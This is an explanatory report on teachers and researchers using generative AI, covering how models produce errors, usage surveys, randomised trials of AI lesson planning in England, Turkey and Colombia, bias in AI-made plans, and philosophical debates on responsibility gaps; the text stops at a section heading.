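# Planning lessons and writing research with generative AI: responsibility, authorship and disclosure

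## What does it mean to plan a lesson or write a paper with AI?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code on request. In this report, the term mainly refers to large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Teachers use it to prepare lesson plans, worksheets, slides and quizzes. Researchers use it to summarise published work, correct their English and write programs that analyse their data, and some published papers now contain text generated by language models. Teachers present the results to pupils and researchers present them to journal readers, so somebody has to answer for any errors.

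Journals usually ask researchers about AI use when they submit a paper, while schools often don't ask teachers about it when they print a worksheet. Much of this difference comes from the different purposes of lesson plans and research papers.

### How a language model produces text, and errors

A language model is a very large set of numbers. A company adjusts those numbers using an enormous amount of text until the model is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The company then trains the model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and people's ratings. When a teacher asks for a lesson on the seasons, the software splits the request into tokens, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many current models also work through intermediate steps before answering,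 search the web, or run code and use the result.

The basic procedure has no step that checks whether a sentence is true. A sentence about the tilt of the Earth's axis will nearly always be right, because the training text contains that fact many thousands of times. A sentence on a subject that the training text barely covers will sound just as confident, and may be false. Readers have trouble noticing these errors because they rarely come with the vague or clumsy writing that often shows a human writer is out of their depth.

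AI-generated references are especially prone to error because a citation's fixed form (surnames, year, title, journal, volume, pages) is easy to reproduce even when the model lacks the details. When asked for studies on a narrow question, a model may combine a real researcher's name, a plausible title and a real journal into a citation for a work that does not exist. This is called a fabricated reference. In a miscitation, the work exists but does not support the claim it is cited for. Web search makes fabricated references rarer, since the model can copy the details from an existing page, but it does less to prevent miscitations.

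Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, runs a test of factual questions that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but does not penalise declining to answer. The firm uses it to calculate a "hallucination rate": the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly that it answers wrongly instead of declining. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late-October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its stronger Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later the firm tested OpenAI's next release and found rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

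Each percentage is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 of every 100 questions correctly. Of the other 42, it got 11% wrong, or between four and five questions, and declined the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% and an overall score of 48 (right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions), which together imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones. It therefore gave more right answers than Gemini but also nearly four times as many wrong ones. Buying a more capable model does not protect against this kind of error. GPT-6.2 Astra came second of all models for accuracy on this test and still guessed on most of what it could not answer.

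The questions are also hard. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, it dropped questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, so earlier figures can't safely be compared with the new ones. Most science for twelve-year-olds is well within what these models get right. They are much more likely to make mistakes when asked for the latest studies on a specialised question, and researchers make such requests all the time.

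### Drafting and refining

People use these models to draft, where the AI produces content, or to refine, where it edits, shortens, translates or adapts content that a person supplied. The two uses carry different risks.

Fortune (2025) described a teacher who uses AI for both drafting and refining. ChatGPT gave Sepúlveda, who teaches at a dual language school in Dallas, an explanation of the shapes and angles on a soccer field, questions to start a class conversation, and a project in which pupils design their own field or stadium with rulers and protractors. This is drafting, because both the ideas and the wording came from the software. Sepúlveda also has ChatGPT translate everything into Spanish, which is refining. In research, asking AI to write an introduction to a paper on reading difficulties is drafting, and asking it to correct the grammar of an introduction the researcher has already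 written is refining.

Refining leaves an original to check the result against. Someone who reads both languages can compare the Spanish worksheet with the English one and look for changes. A drafted worksheet has no original, so the teacher has to check it against their own knowledge of the subject or a book.

This distinction is less clear in ordinary use. A researcher who pastes in eight bullet points and asks for two paragraphs has supplied the facts, but the model supplies the connections between them, and even a "therefore" can be a claim. When a model shortens text, "may reduce anxiety in some pupils" can easily become "reduces anxiety". Summarising can fall on either side of the distinction. If the researcher uploads twelve papers and asks for a digest, the researcher has supplied the content and can compare the result with the papers. If the researcher only names the topic, the model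 both chooses the papers and drafts the summary.

### How many teachers use AI

*Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 59% of US K-12 educators (kindergarten to the end of secondary school) used AI tools in their work in the 2025-26 school year. This is the newest figure, from a survey by the polling company Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, a charity that funds education programmes. Gallup questioned 1,952 educators between 28 July and 14 August 2026, according to Utecht's (2026) blog post *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*. Use was highest among educators in their forties (67%) and lowest among those aged 60 and over (46%).

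That figure covers more than lesson planning, because Gallup counted chatbots and also adaptive learning systems, which adjust exercises to each pupil's answers. The best numbers for particular tasks are a year older. Malek Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* reported that six in ten teachers had used an AI tool for work in the 2024-25 school year. Only 37% used one at least monthly to prepare lessons, 33% to make worksheets or activities, and 28% to modify materials for particular pupils. Preparing lessons and making worksheets are mostly drafting, while modifying materials is refining.

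Teachers' use of AI has levelled off. Gallup's total barely changed between the two school years, and *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the research centre of the trade newspaper *Education Week* also found use steady over the past year. Even so, nearly three in four of the 545 teachers in an NPR/Ipsos poll expected AI to have bigger implications for education than the internet or computers had, according to *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (Michigan Public, 2026).

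Other surveys give much higher totals. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, found that 85% of teachers used AI in 2024-25, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). That is 25 points above Gallup's figure for the same year. The gap is too wide to be chance, and the two organisations probably asked about different things. For example, a teacher who tried a chatbot once might be counted in only one of the surveys.

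Teachers mostly say that AI saves them time. Utecht reports that among the AI users in Gallup's 2026 survey, 13% felt they had gained a lot of time for the work they care about most, such as helping pupils, and 51% felt they had gained some, while 29% noticed no effect and 7% felt they had lost time. Some of the time saved may go into other work. TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* gives YouGov figures from August 2026 showing that about 80% of teachers used AI at work, but only 35% worked fewer hours and 55% worked the same.

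### What a lesson plan and a research paper are for

In a lesson plan, the teacher sets down what pupils should know or be able to do by the end, what they will do and in what order, which materials they need, and how to find out whether they have understood. A good plan also allows for problems, such as a pupil who finishes in five minutes or a misconception that half the class shares. The teacher who wrote the plan is its main reader. A substitute teacher or an inspector may also look at it, but pupils see only the lesson and the worksheet. Teachers have always adapted material from textbooks, colleagues and websites, and nobody expects them to credit these sources on a worksheet. Usually no one checks the material before the lesson, but errors tend to surface quickly when a pupil raises a hand, and the teacher can correct them with the same class the next day.

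A research paper is a public claim to have found something out, and it stays on the record. The researchers write a manuscript and agree on who will be listed as authors. They send it to a journal, usually with declarations about funding, competing interests and, increasingly, AI. An editor either rejects it at once or sends it to two or three peer reviewers, other researchers in the field who mostly work unpaid. The reviewers report on the method, the argument and the conclusions. The editor then rejects the paper, accepts it or asks for changes, which is the most common outcome for papers that aren't rejected. The researchers revise the paper and reply to the reports point by point, and one or two more rounds may follow. After acceptance, the journal edits the text, sends proofs and publishes. This commonly takes months, and many researchers post the manuscript online as a preprint before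 submitting it.

Peer reviewers seldom rerun the analysis or open every reference, so they take much of what a manuscript reports on trust. After publication, other scientists may build on the result, officials may cite it, and committees may count it towards a job or a grant. The journal can correct or retract the paper, but it cannot reach everyone who has already relied on it. This is why the named authors bear so much responsibility for the paper.

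### Two cases

A science teacher has to teach the seasons to a class of twelve-year-olds and asks a language model for a fifty-minute lesson plan and a worksheet with an answer key. The draft arrives in under a minute. The teacher cuts an activity that is too long, swaps an example, rewrites two questions in simpler words and prints thirty copies. One question asks for the hours of daylight in the school's town in June and December, and the figures in the answer key came from the model. They look reasonable, and the teacher does not check them.

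The second case is an education researcher who is studying whether written feedback on homework improves reading. English is the researcher's third language. The researcher uses AI to summarise the earlier literature, to polish the English of a manuscript that the researcher wrote, and to write the code that analyses the pupils' test scores. The summary may credit a study with a result it did not have. The polishing may turn a cautious sentence into a firm one. The code, which does not appear in the paper, may silently drop every pupil with a missing score and so change the answer.

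The teacher's worksheet is mostly lightly edited AI text, and an error in it reaches one class. The researcher wrote most of the paper's prose but not the code behind its main result. The paper is the more serious case by most measures other than the number of AI-written words.

### Responsibility, authorship and disclosure

In its plainest sense, responsibility means having to answer for a piece of work and correct it if it is wrong. Authorship means having made the work and claiming it as one's own, with the credit that follows. Disclosure means telling the people who receive the work that AI helped make it, usually by naming the tool and saying what it did.

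Responsibility, authorship and disclosure often go together in everyday work, so they are easy to confuse, but one can be present without the others. A teacher who photocopies a page from a textbook is responsible for choosing it but is not its author, and the publisher's name at the bottom of the page shows where it came from. A minister who reads out a speechwriter's text is responsible for every word, and hardly anyone expects a note about who wrote it. When a drug company pays a writer to draft an article and a professor signs it, the byline names an author who did not write it, and this is a scandal because it is concealed.

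Disclosure does not shift responsibility. If an education researcher states in a paper that a language model wrote the analysis code, readers learn where to look for mistakes, but the researcher still has to answer for a wrong result. The statement does not make the model an author or show that the researcher understood the code. A researcher could write every sentence of a paper, disclose the AI's part in full, and still be unable to explain to a reviewer why the code left out forty pupils.

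Responsibility, authorship and disclosure apply differently to the science teacher. The teacher gave out the worksheet, so pupils and parents will hold the teacher responsible if the daylight figures are wrong. Authorship hardly comes up, because no one was going to put a name on the worksheet. The teacher also has to decide whether to tell pupils that AI drafted it, a question that seldom came up with textbooks because they already carried their publishers' names.

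## Does AI-assisted lesson planning serve pupils?

A science teacher who uses an AI-drafted worksheet saves some time, but the class may or may not learn as much about the seasons as it would from one the teacher wrote. Teachers' impressions can't settle this. Comparing classes that do and don't use AI is little better, because teachers who choose to use it may differ from their colleagues in experience, workload or enthusiasm. Researchers therefore run randomised trials, which assign the tool to teachers by chance so that the two groups should be alike on average in everything else.

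Trials in England measured teachers' planning time and the quality of their material. A trial in Turkey also measured the effects on pupils, and its results were worse.

### Planning time in England

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials of teaching methods in English schools, published the first large trial of AI-assisted lesson planning, *Could using ChatGPT and guide cut teachers’ planning time?*, in December 2024. It involved 259 teachers in 68 secondary schools. Of these, 129 teachers in 34 schools were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, with an online guide, to prepare science lessons for pupils aged 11 to 14. The evaluators, from the National Foundation for Educational Research, asked the others not to use generative AI for planning.

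In the trial reported in the Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on planning and the comparison group 81.5 minutes, a saving of 31%. An expert panel reviewed lesson material without knowing which of it came from ChatGPT, and quality did not appear to suffer. The evaluators compared planning time and material, not exam results, although the education blogger Pedro (2026) cites the trial in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?* as a precedent for exam results holding up.

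The charity published a follow-up in October 2026 on Aila, a planning assistant from Oak National Academy, which provides free lessons for English schools. The teacher picks a year group, subject and topic, and Aila returns some activities and a learning objective based on the National Curriculum. The teacher then refines the plan, with or without Aila. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports a ten-week trial in autumn 2025 with 464 teachers of pupils aged seven to eleven, in 108 schools. Teachers in the comparison group had to avoid Aila but could use any other AI tool, so the evaluators were comparing Aila with ordinary planning, which by then involved some AI.

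Teachers in the Aila group spent about two and a half hours a week on preparation, 49 minutes (24%) less than the three hours and 19 minutes spent by the comparison group. Independent teachers judged the material no worse.

Yet the teachers rarely used Aila. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that 81% of the group tried it at least once, but that it was used for only around 7% of lessons in an average week, and less as the weeks went on. Such light use is hard to reconcile with the time saved. If a primary teacher has 25 lessons a week, 7% is fewer than two, so saving 49 minutes means saving about 28 minutes on each. The comparison group spent only about eight minutes per lesson on average. The low use and the large saving could both be right if teachers used Aila only for lessons they had to plan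 from scratch, which take far longer than most. But the teachers also knew which group they were in and recorded their own hours in weekly diaries, so some may have reported a saving because they expected one. The charity gives the result its "high" security rating, largely for the rigour of the design, which doesn't guarantee that the diaries are accurate.

New teachers and those less sure of their subject gained most, and the charity suggests that such tools may be particularly valuable to them. The Turkish results give some reason to doubt this.

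### The trial in Turkey

In June 2026, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth of the University of Pennsylvania released a draft paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, on what happens to pupils when their teachers plan with AI. They ran an experiment in a chain of middle and high schools in Turkey. For ten weeks in spring 2025, some teachers had access to a planning assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while others taught as usual.

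According to the newsletter article *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, the researchers randomly assigned 85 subject departments in 14 schools to teach as usual, to have access to the tool, or to have access and also receive emails that reported on the teachers' use and encouraged more of it. They randomised whole departments because teachers in the same department often share material, so a worksheet from a teacher with the tool could easily have reached the class of a teacher without it. The tool drew on a database of material from the official curriculum and had ready-made settings for planning, homework, exams, misconceptions, feedback and adapting work to different pupils. Teachers who received it had an hour's training.

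The researchers measured pupils' intrinsic motivation, or wanting to do something for its own sake, by asking how enjoyable, interesting and important they found each course. It was 0.11 standard deviations lower in courses whose teachers had the tool. Results in external exams did not change on average.

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and on many scales about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of it. A fall of 0.11 standard deviations is small. If 100 pupils from the comparison group were ranked from least to most motivated, the middle pupil of the AI group would rank about 46th instead of 50th. If one pupil were picked at random from each group, the AI group's pupil would be the less motivated about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

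Small effects are normal in education. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) cites an earlier review in which the average effect across more than 700 randomised trials of education programmes was about 0.10 standard deviations. Those trials measured test scores, so the comparison is loose, but the Turkish pupils lost about as much interest as a typical programme adds in achievement. No teacher could have noticed this from the classroom, because chance alone commonly puts the average motivation of a class of thirty 0.18 standard deviations above or below its expected level.

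Average exam results obscure a difference between pupils of lower-performing and stronger teachers. In *Efficient ≠ Good*, Kirschner, an educational psychologist and critic of the rush to AI in schools, reports that achievement fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183 among pupils of the lower-performing teachers. Kirschner adds that pupils of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm and perhaps a small gain.

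Teachers labelled "lower-performing" are not necessarily weaker teachers. The researchers based the label on how a teacher's classes had done before the experiment, compared with those of other teachers in the same department. A class can have low marks because the school gave that teacher the pupils who were struggling. The researchers adjusted the exam results for earlier performance, which helps, but the split could still reflect something about weaker pupils rather than weaker teachers. Perhaps a generic worksheet does more damage to a pupil who doesn't already follow the subject.

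Exam scores bunched near the top in both groups, which left little room to show improvement and may also have hidden modest losses. The finding of no average change is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that AI-assisted planning did no harm. Changes may have been easier to detect in classes with lower marks, where scores had more room to rise.

Accounts of the trial disagree about its size. Kirschner and *The Classroom AI Reality Check* give 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in 14 schools, while Edutopia's *Using AI for Lesson Planning* gives more than 500 teachers and about 14,000 pupils in 24 schools. Kirschner's account explains the larger pupil figure, since the analysis covered more than 14,000 pupil-course observations and a pupil who rates five courses contributes five of them. The larger counts of teachers and schools may include everyone who started the experiment, before the researchers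 narrowed the sample. If so, the analysis left out more than half the teachers, and it would matter a good deal whether those teachers came evenly from all three groups.

Three other features of the design limit what the trial can show. The researchers did not measure motivation at the start, so they rely on chance to have made the groups equally motivated. Barshay (2026) points out in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* that teachers in the comparison group could use any AI tool they liked. If AI planning in general makes lessons duller, the measured loss is too small. But this assistant may also have been worse than the tools the other teachers chose. Finally, the researchers did not watch lessons or analyse the worksheets that teachers made.

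### Why pupils might have lost interest

Sungu's own explanation, given to Barshay, is that with AI-generated material "you're losing your personal voice," and uniform material becomes a bit more boring. A teacher's jokes, local examples and ways of explaining help hold a class's attention, and a model that serves every teacher will tend to leave them out.

The drop in motivation fits this account. The drop was larger in the courses of teachers who had used AI heavily before the trial, which also fits if those teachers relied more on the new tool. However, heavy users had presumably already given up some of their own voice, and those in the comparison group could keep using other software. Both points suggest that the gap between the groups should have been smaller for heavy users. Edutopia quotes the paper's claim that pupils' motivation "scales with the intensity of their teachers' AI use",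 but the trial did not randomly assign how intensively each teacher used the tool. A teacher who is short of time or tired of a course may both use more AI and teach the course less well.

Edutopia also concludes that pupils sense when a lesson is AI-made even if nobody tells them. The ratings can't show this, because a pupil who finds a worksheet dull will mark the course down without knowing where the worksheet came from.

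Another explanation is that teachers handed out drafts with little editing. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revise AI output and that weaker ones are more likely to use it as it is. Logs of teachers' conversations with the tool give this some support. About two-thirds of conversations were about producing materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, and only 16% concerned instructional support such as misconceptions, feedback or adapting work to different pupils. The median conversation had two prompts, which Sungu and colleagues take as a sign that teachers accepted the output with little revision.

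The logs record only what happened inside the tool, though. A teacher can get a worksheet in two prompts, paste it into a word processor and spend half an hour rewriting it. In the Aila trial, many teachers adapted the output before using it. The number of prompts is weak evidence of how much teachers edited, and the analysis did not include the worksheets, which could have shown this.

Kirschner argues that the harm begins earlier, during planning. In Kirschner's view, choosing examples, guessing what pupils will get wrong and deciding what comes next are a central part of teaching, and teachers come to understand their subject and their class by doing them. A teacher who skips this work arrives at the lesson less prepared, however good the worksheet is. If Kirschner is right, AI planning should lower achievement where teachers have the least knowledge to fall back on. The researchers found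 roughly this, subject to the doubts about who the lower-performing teachers were. The harm should also grow over the years as teachers' skills weaken, which a ten-week experiment can't test.

Sungu and colleagues also asked teachers whether AI helps or harms learning. The average answer did not change, but teachers who had used AI heavily before the trial became more pessimistic and light users became more optimistic. The researchers suggest that initial awe fades as teachers notice the drawbacks. The shifts may instead reflect regression to the mean. If heavy users began with unusually high opinions and light users with unusually low ones, both groups would tend to give more moderate answers the second time.

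Classroom observations would help to distinguish between these explanations. A trial of guidance on Microsoft's Copilot assistant in English colleges that teach 16- to 19-year-olds will include some lesson observations and collect teaching material from around half the teachers. The trial will run from February to May 2027, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*.

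### Better results with more support

Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales report gains from an AI planning tool in Bogotá, Colombia, though their results are early and fragile. They offered mathematics teachers in low-income public secondary schools a platform called ShaIA. Before ShaIA produces a plan, the teacher describes the class by choosing 10 to 15 relevant factors from a list of 35, then selects strategies for including those pupils. The training consisted of an opening session, three workshops, four school visits and three webinars. It cost about $830 per teacher, out of a programme total of roughly $1,100.

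After about three months, pupils in the schools with ShaIA scored around 0.2 standard deviations higher in mathematics, mostly because of better results in probability and statistics and in problem solving. The abstract gives a range of 0.2 to 0.4, but the upper figure depends on comparisons within matched groups of schools, to which only eight schools could contribute. The evidence for the lower figure is also weak. Some schools declined to take part, a few in the comparison group received the tool, and the researchers reached only 29 schools for this round of tests. In the 20 schools where the random assignment had gone as designed, the gain was between 0.06 and 0.13, which chance could easily produce. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales call the results preliminary, and they planned the final tests for the end of the 2026 school year.

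If the gain holds up, several things may explain why Bogotá differed from Turkey. The Colombian pupils started from low scores and had room to improve. Their teachers had far more than an hour's training. The software also made teachers think about who was in the class before it produced any materials, while the Turkish teachers could simply ask for a worksheet. The Turkish tool did have a setting for adapting work to different pupils, but nothing made teachers use it.

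*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on courses whose instructors proposed their own uses of AI and had technical help in carrying them out. Classes were randomly assigned to go ahead that term or wait. The researchers measured learning for 4,768 students and counted an assessment as AI-proof only if a verifiable procedure stopped students from using AI. A rule in the syllabus was not enough. Learning improved, but the instructors were designing uses of AI for their courses rather than asking it for lesson plans, so the trial provides little evidence about planning in schools. It does show that teachers can use AI without harming students' learning.

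### What AI-made lesson plans contain

Other researchers have examined the plans themselves rather than their use in classrooms. Liu (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans*, asked five chatbots for a sixty-minute physics lesson on the electromagnetic spectrum, using three styles of prompt, and analysed the fifteen plans by computer. Liu sorted the learning objectives with Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used ranking of mental tasks from remembering and understanding, through applying and analysing, to evaluating and creating. The objectives were mostly at the bottom two levels, where pupils recall or explain the spectrum, and pupils seldom had to use it to work something out.

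Fifteen plans on one topic are a small sample, and Liu had no teacher-written plans to compare them with. Teachers also write plenty of objectives that begin with "describe". Liu asked the chatbots for clear objectives and engaging activities but never for analysis or evaluation, so a teacher who asked for those might well get them. Liu also says the chatbots wrote the plans in June 2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models. OpenAI and Anthropic had not released those models by then, so either the date or the model names must be wrong.

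Liu's review of earlier work describes similar weaknesses. Baytak looked at 18 plans that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote for twelve- and thirteen-year-olds. The plans had clear objectives and sensible sequences, but the objectives were narrower than the state standards. Powell and Courchesne found factual errors and made-up resources in science plans for six-year-olds. Dornburg and Davin found that plans for language lessons could look coherent without getting more demanding as the lesson went on, and that more detailed prompts produced more complete plans.

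One study in the review did test pupils. Karaman and Göksu taught a five-week mathematics unit to 24 eight- and nine-year-olds from ChatGPT's plans and to 15 others from teachers' plans. Both groups improved by just over twenty points, with no significant difference between them. Liu takes this to mean that the AI plans were at least as effective. But a study of 39 children could detect only a very large difference, so it can't rule out an effect the size of the Turkish one.

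AI-generated civics lessons also rely mostly on simple tasks. In a larger study published in 2025, Torrey Trust and Robert Maloy, education researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and their colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for civics lessons for thirteen-year-olds and analysed more than 300 plans. The great majority of activities called for basic thinking, such as recalling or summarising, and few plans included the experiences of marginalised groups. This matters more in civics than in most subjects, because pupils are supposed to learn to weigh arguments and to see how the same law affects different people.

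In 2025, Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested AI teacher assistants for bias. Its testers asked for plans to manage a pupil's difficult behaviour and changed only the pupil's name, using names common among white Americans and names common among Black Americans. The plans for pupils with Black-sounding names tended to be harsher. No single plan looked unfair, and the testers saw the pattern only when they compared many plans.

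A teacher can't catch this kind of fault by checking carefully. They can check the daylight figures on the seasons worksheet against an almanac in a minute. But when they ask for a behaviour plan for one pupil, they see only that plan, which looks reasonable, and not what the software would have produced for the same pupil under another name. Only the company that sells the tool, a school authority or an outside tester is in a position to run that comparison.

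### Who gains and who pays

Sungu and colleagues say their findings point to a principal-agent problem, in which someone acting on behalf of another has interests of their own. Teachers plan lessons on behalf of pupils. When AI drafts the plan, the teacher saves time immediately, while pupils bear any loss in the quality of the lesson. The pupils did not choose the tool and cannot know what they would otherwise have been taught.

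Teachers are not well placed to notice the loss either. According to Edutopia, 64% of teachers in Gallup's 2026 survey said that AI improves the quality of material they adapt for pupils' needs. They may be right about the material, but they are judging what is on the page, and they cannot see an effect the size of the Turkish one in a single class.

Saving time is not selfish in itself. Almost all the teachers in the Aila trial said planning was a source of stress. A rested teacher may teach better, and one who doesn't burn out may stay in the job, which would help pupils over several years, a benefit a ten-week trial can't detect. Textbooks save time too, and few people think it's unfair to pupils when teachers use them.

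Whether AI-assisted planning serves pupils depends partly on where the saved hours go. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It* that 51% of the AI users in YouGov's August 2026 poll said AI had reduced their workload, but only about a third were working fewer hours. Another 4% were working more. One in ten said AI had increased their workload, according to Kenney (2026) in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*. A saved hour may make up for a plainer worksheet if it goes into feedback for pupils, but not if the school fills it with another duty.

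Any loss may also be unequal. In Turkey, the fall in achievement was among pupils of lower-performing teachers, and Kirschner argues that these pupils often have the least help at home. Kirschner acknowledges that this goes beyond the trial, which did not measure family income. He bases the claim that low-achieving pupils get weaker teachers on a 2003 conference presentation. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, an October 2025 review of more than 800 papers, found that studies able to show cause and effect had barely examined educational equity.

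The English and Turkish results could both be true of the same teacher. Someone new to the job, or teaching outside their own subject, may save the most time with AI and also be the least able to spot a poor explanation or a missing step. A school that gives such a teacher a planning tool to ease the workload should expect some of the time saved to go into checking the material, and it shares responsibility if nobody checks it.

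How the teacher uses the tool may matter more than whether they use it. *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, by a former Spanish teacher, describes using AI to make cartoons for listening practice, with a script that uses the exact word for "brown" that the class has already learned. The teacher decides what the pupils need and the software produces it, which is close to refining. In Turkey, teachers mostly asked the tool for the lesson material itself. None of these trials assigned some teachers to draft with AI and others only to refine, so we can only guess how far that difference protects pupils.

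## Who is responsible when AI-drafted work is wrong?

Suppose the answer key for the seasons worksheet gives the school's town sixteen and a half hours of daylight in June and ten in December. At least one figure must be wrong, because outside the polar regions the longest and shortest days of the year add up to a little over 24 hours. A teacher who knew that rule would have spotted the mistake in seconds, but this one missed it and printed thirty copies. Now a pupil has looked up the real figure on a phone.

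The pupil wants to know why the sheet is wrong, a parent may want to know whose fault it is, and the head may want to know what kind of teacher prints figures without checking them. These are different questions, but people use the word "responsible" in all of them.

### Three senses of responsibility

Shoemaker (2011) argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that people use three distinct conceptions of responsibility. An act is attributable to someone if it expresses their character, so others can fairly call them generous, cruel or careless for it. Someone is answerable for an act if others can ask for and judge their reasons. Someone is accountable if others may blame or sanction them for failing to meet a demand that their relationship imposes.

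Shoemaker illustrates answerability and accountability with a married couple. George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, although she keeps hinting that she would like something else. He is answerable for his thoughtlessness, and Martha is disappointed. In another version, George has several affairs. He is accountable for them, and Martha is angry enough to swing a golf club at him.

The wrong December figure doesn't reflect on the teacher's character, because the teacher didn't choose it, but the decision to print it without checking might. Failing to check one figure late at night is little evidence of carelessness. A teacher who has handed out unread AI worksheets since September is careless, and a colleague can fairly say so when the error comes to light.

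The teacher can answer for part of the worksheet. They can explain that it asks about daylight because comparing June with December shows pupils the effect of the Earth's tilt. But their only explanation for the ten hours of daylight it gives for December is that the software produced the number.

A teacher is still accountable for a wrong number in an AI-drafted worksheet, and pupils can fairly expect the teacher to correct it. A sanction would be too harsh for that mistake, but not if the worksheet had told pupils to mix two chemicals that give off a poisonous gas.

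A teacher who uses a model's figure has to take the consequences even if they can't defend it. Textbooks can put teachers in this position too, but a textbook has an author and an editor who could give the reasons for a figure, while there is nobody to ask about the model's.

Smith (2012) replies that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Being responsible for something means that others can, in principle, ask you to justify it, and people's reactions to failures differ only because some failures are worse than others. If Martha lost patience over the carnations and shouted, that would not change who George is or what he is doing. Smith also doubts that attributability is a form of responsibility, because obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a person does, yet few people hold them responsible for it.

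On Smith's account, people are responsible for many unintentional omissions, because what they overlook generally reflects what they think matters. A teacher who didn't check a figure can therefore fairly be asked why, whether or not they have a good answer. Shoemaker would agree that the teacher owes an explanation, but the two disagree about whether a sanction requires anything more than a serious enough failure.

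### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known argument that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. It is fair to hold people responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who then uses the machine meets these conditions and takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. For example, the owner of a candle is responsible if it burns the house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

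Learning machines disrupt this arrangement because their behaviour depends on training and experience, not on written rules that someone else could inspect. Matthias imagines a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and the operator never ordered it. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. On this view, society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

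The argument seems to fit the worksheet in one respect, since neither OpenAI nor the teacher can know in advance what ChatGPT will answer about December in one particular town. But the lift acts by itself, whereas a worksheet does nothing until somebody prints it. The teacher can read it first and decide whether it reaches the class, which is enough control for responsibility, provided the teacher is able to judge what they are reading.

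Another of Matthias's examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. It is meant for rural clinics that have no expert to confirm its diagnoses. A history teacher covering physics for a colleague on leave is in much the same position. They use the planning tool because they don't know physics, which is also why they can't check its work.

Some philosophers reject the gap altogether. Tigard (*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, 2020) argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can stretch to cover new technology. Königs (*Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, 2022) challenges those who worry about gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they would matter. Simpson and Müller accept that some gaps exist but think society can live with them, just as people accept that bridges occasionally collapse through nobody's fault, as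 long as the builders took every reasonable precaution.

The bridge comparison is weak because engineers broadly agree on what precautions are reasonable. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) object that it is an open question whether anyone can set such a standard of care for AI. Few schools could say what counts as a reasonable check of an AI worksheet. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also offer an answer to Königs's question about why responsibility gaps matter, arguing that the more people can legitimately escape blame, the less reason they have to prevent the harm.

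Another way to deal with a responsibility gap, which Nyholm and Lang propose for medical AI, is for the people involved to voluntarily take on some responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. Teachers already do this. A teacher who copied a misprint from a good almanac is not to blame, but would still apologise to the class and correct it. This works well for small errors and conscientious people, but a school can't rely on it for anything serious.

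### Several gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several distinct problems as one. Matthias described one of them, the culpability gap, in which harm occurs but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations produced such gaps long before AI, because each decision passed through so many people that no one person made it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

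A moral accountability gap occurs when people can no longer explain their own conduct. One example is a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software. The same thing happens in a school when a parent asks why one child got an easier worksheet than the child next door, and the teacher can only reply that the program sorted them.

Public bodies also owe explanations to the public. A public accountability gap appears when technical staff and private contractors, whose work outsiders can't easily inspect, make the real decisions. For example, an education authority that buys a planning tool may not know what instructions the vendor has built into it.

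The fourth gap, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the active responsibility gap, arises when people who ought to prevent harm don't realise that the job is theirs, or know it is but lack the training, time or will to do it. This gap matters most for lesson planning because a school can close it without settling any philosophical dispute. The school has to decide who checks what and give those people time to do it.

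### Teacher, head, education authority and vendor

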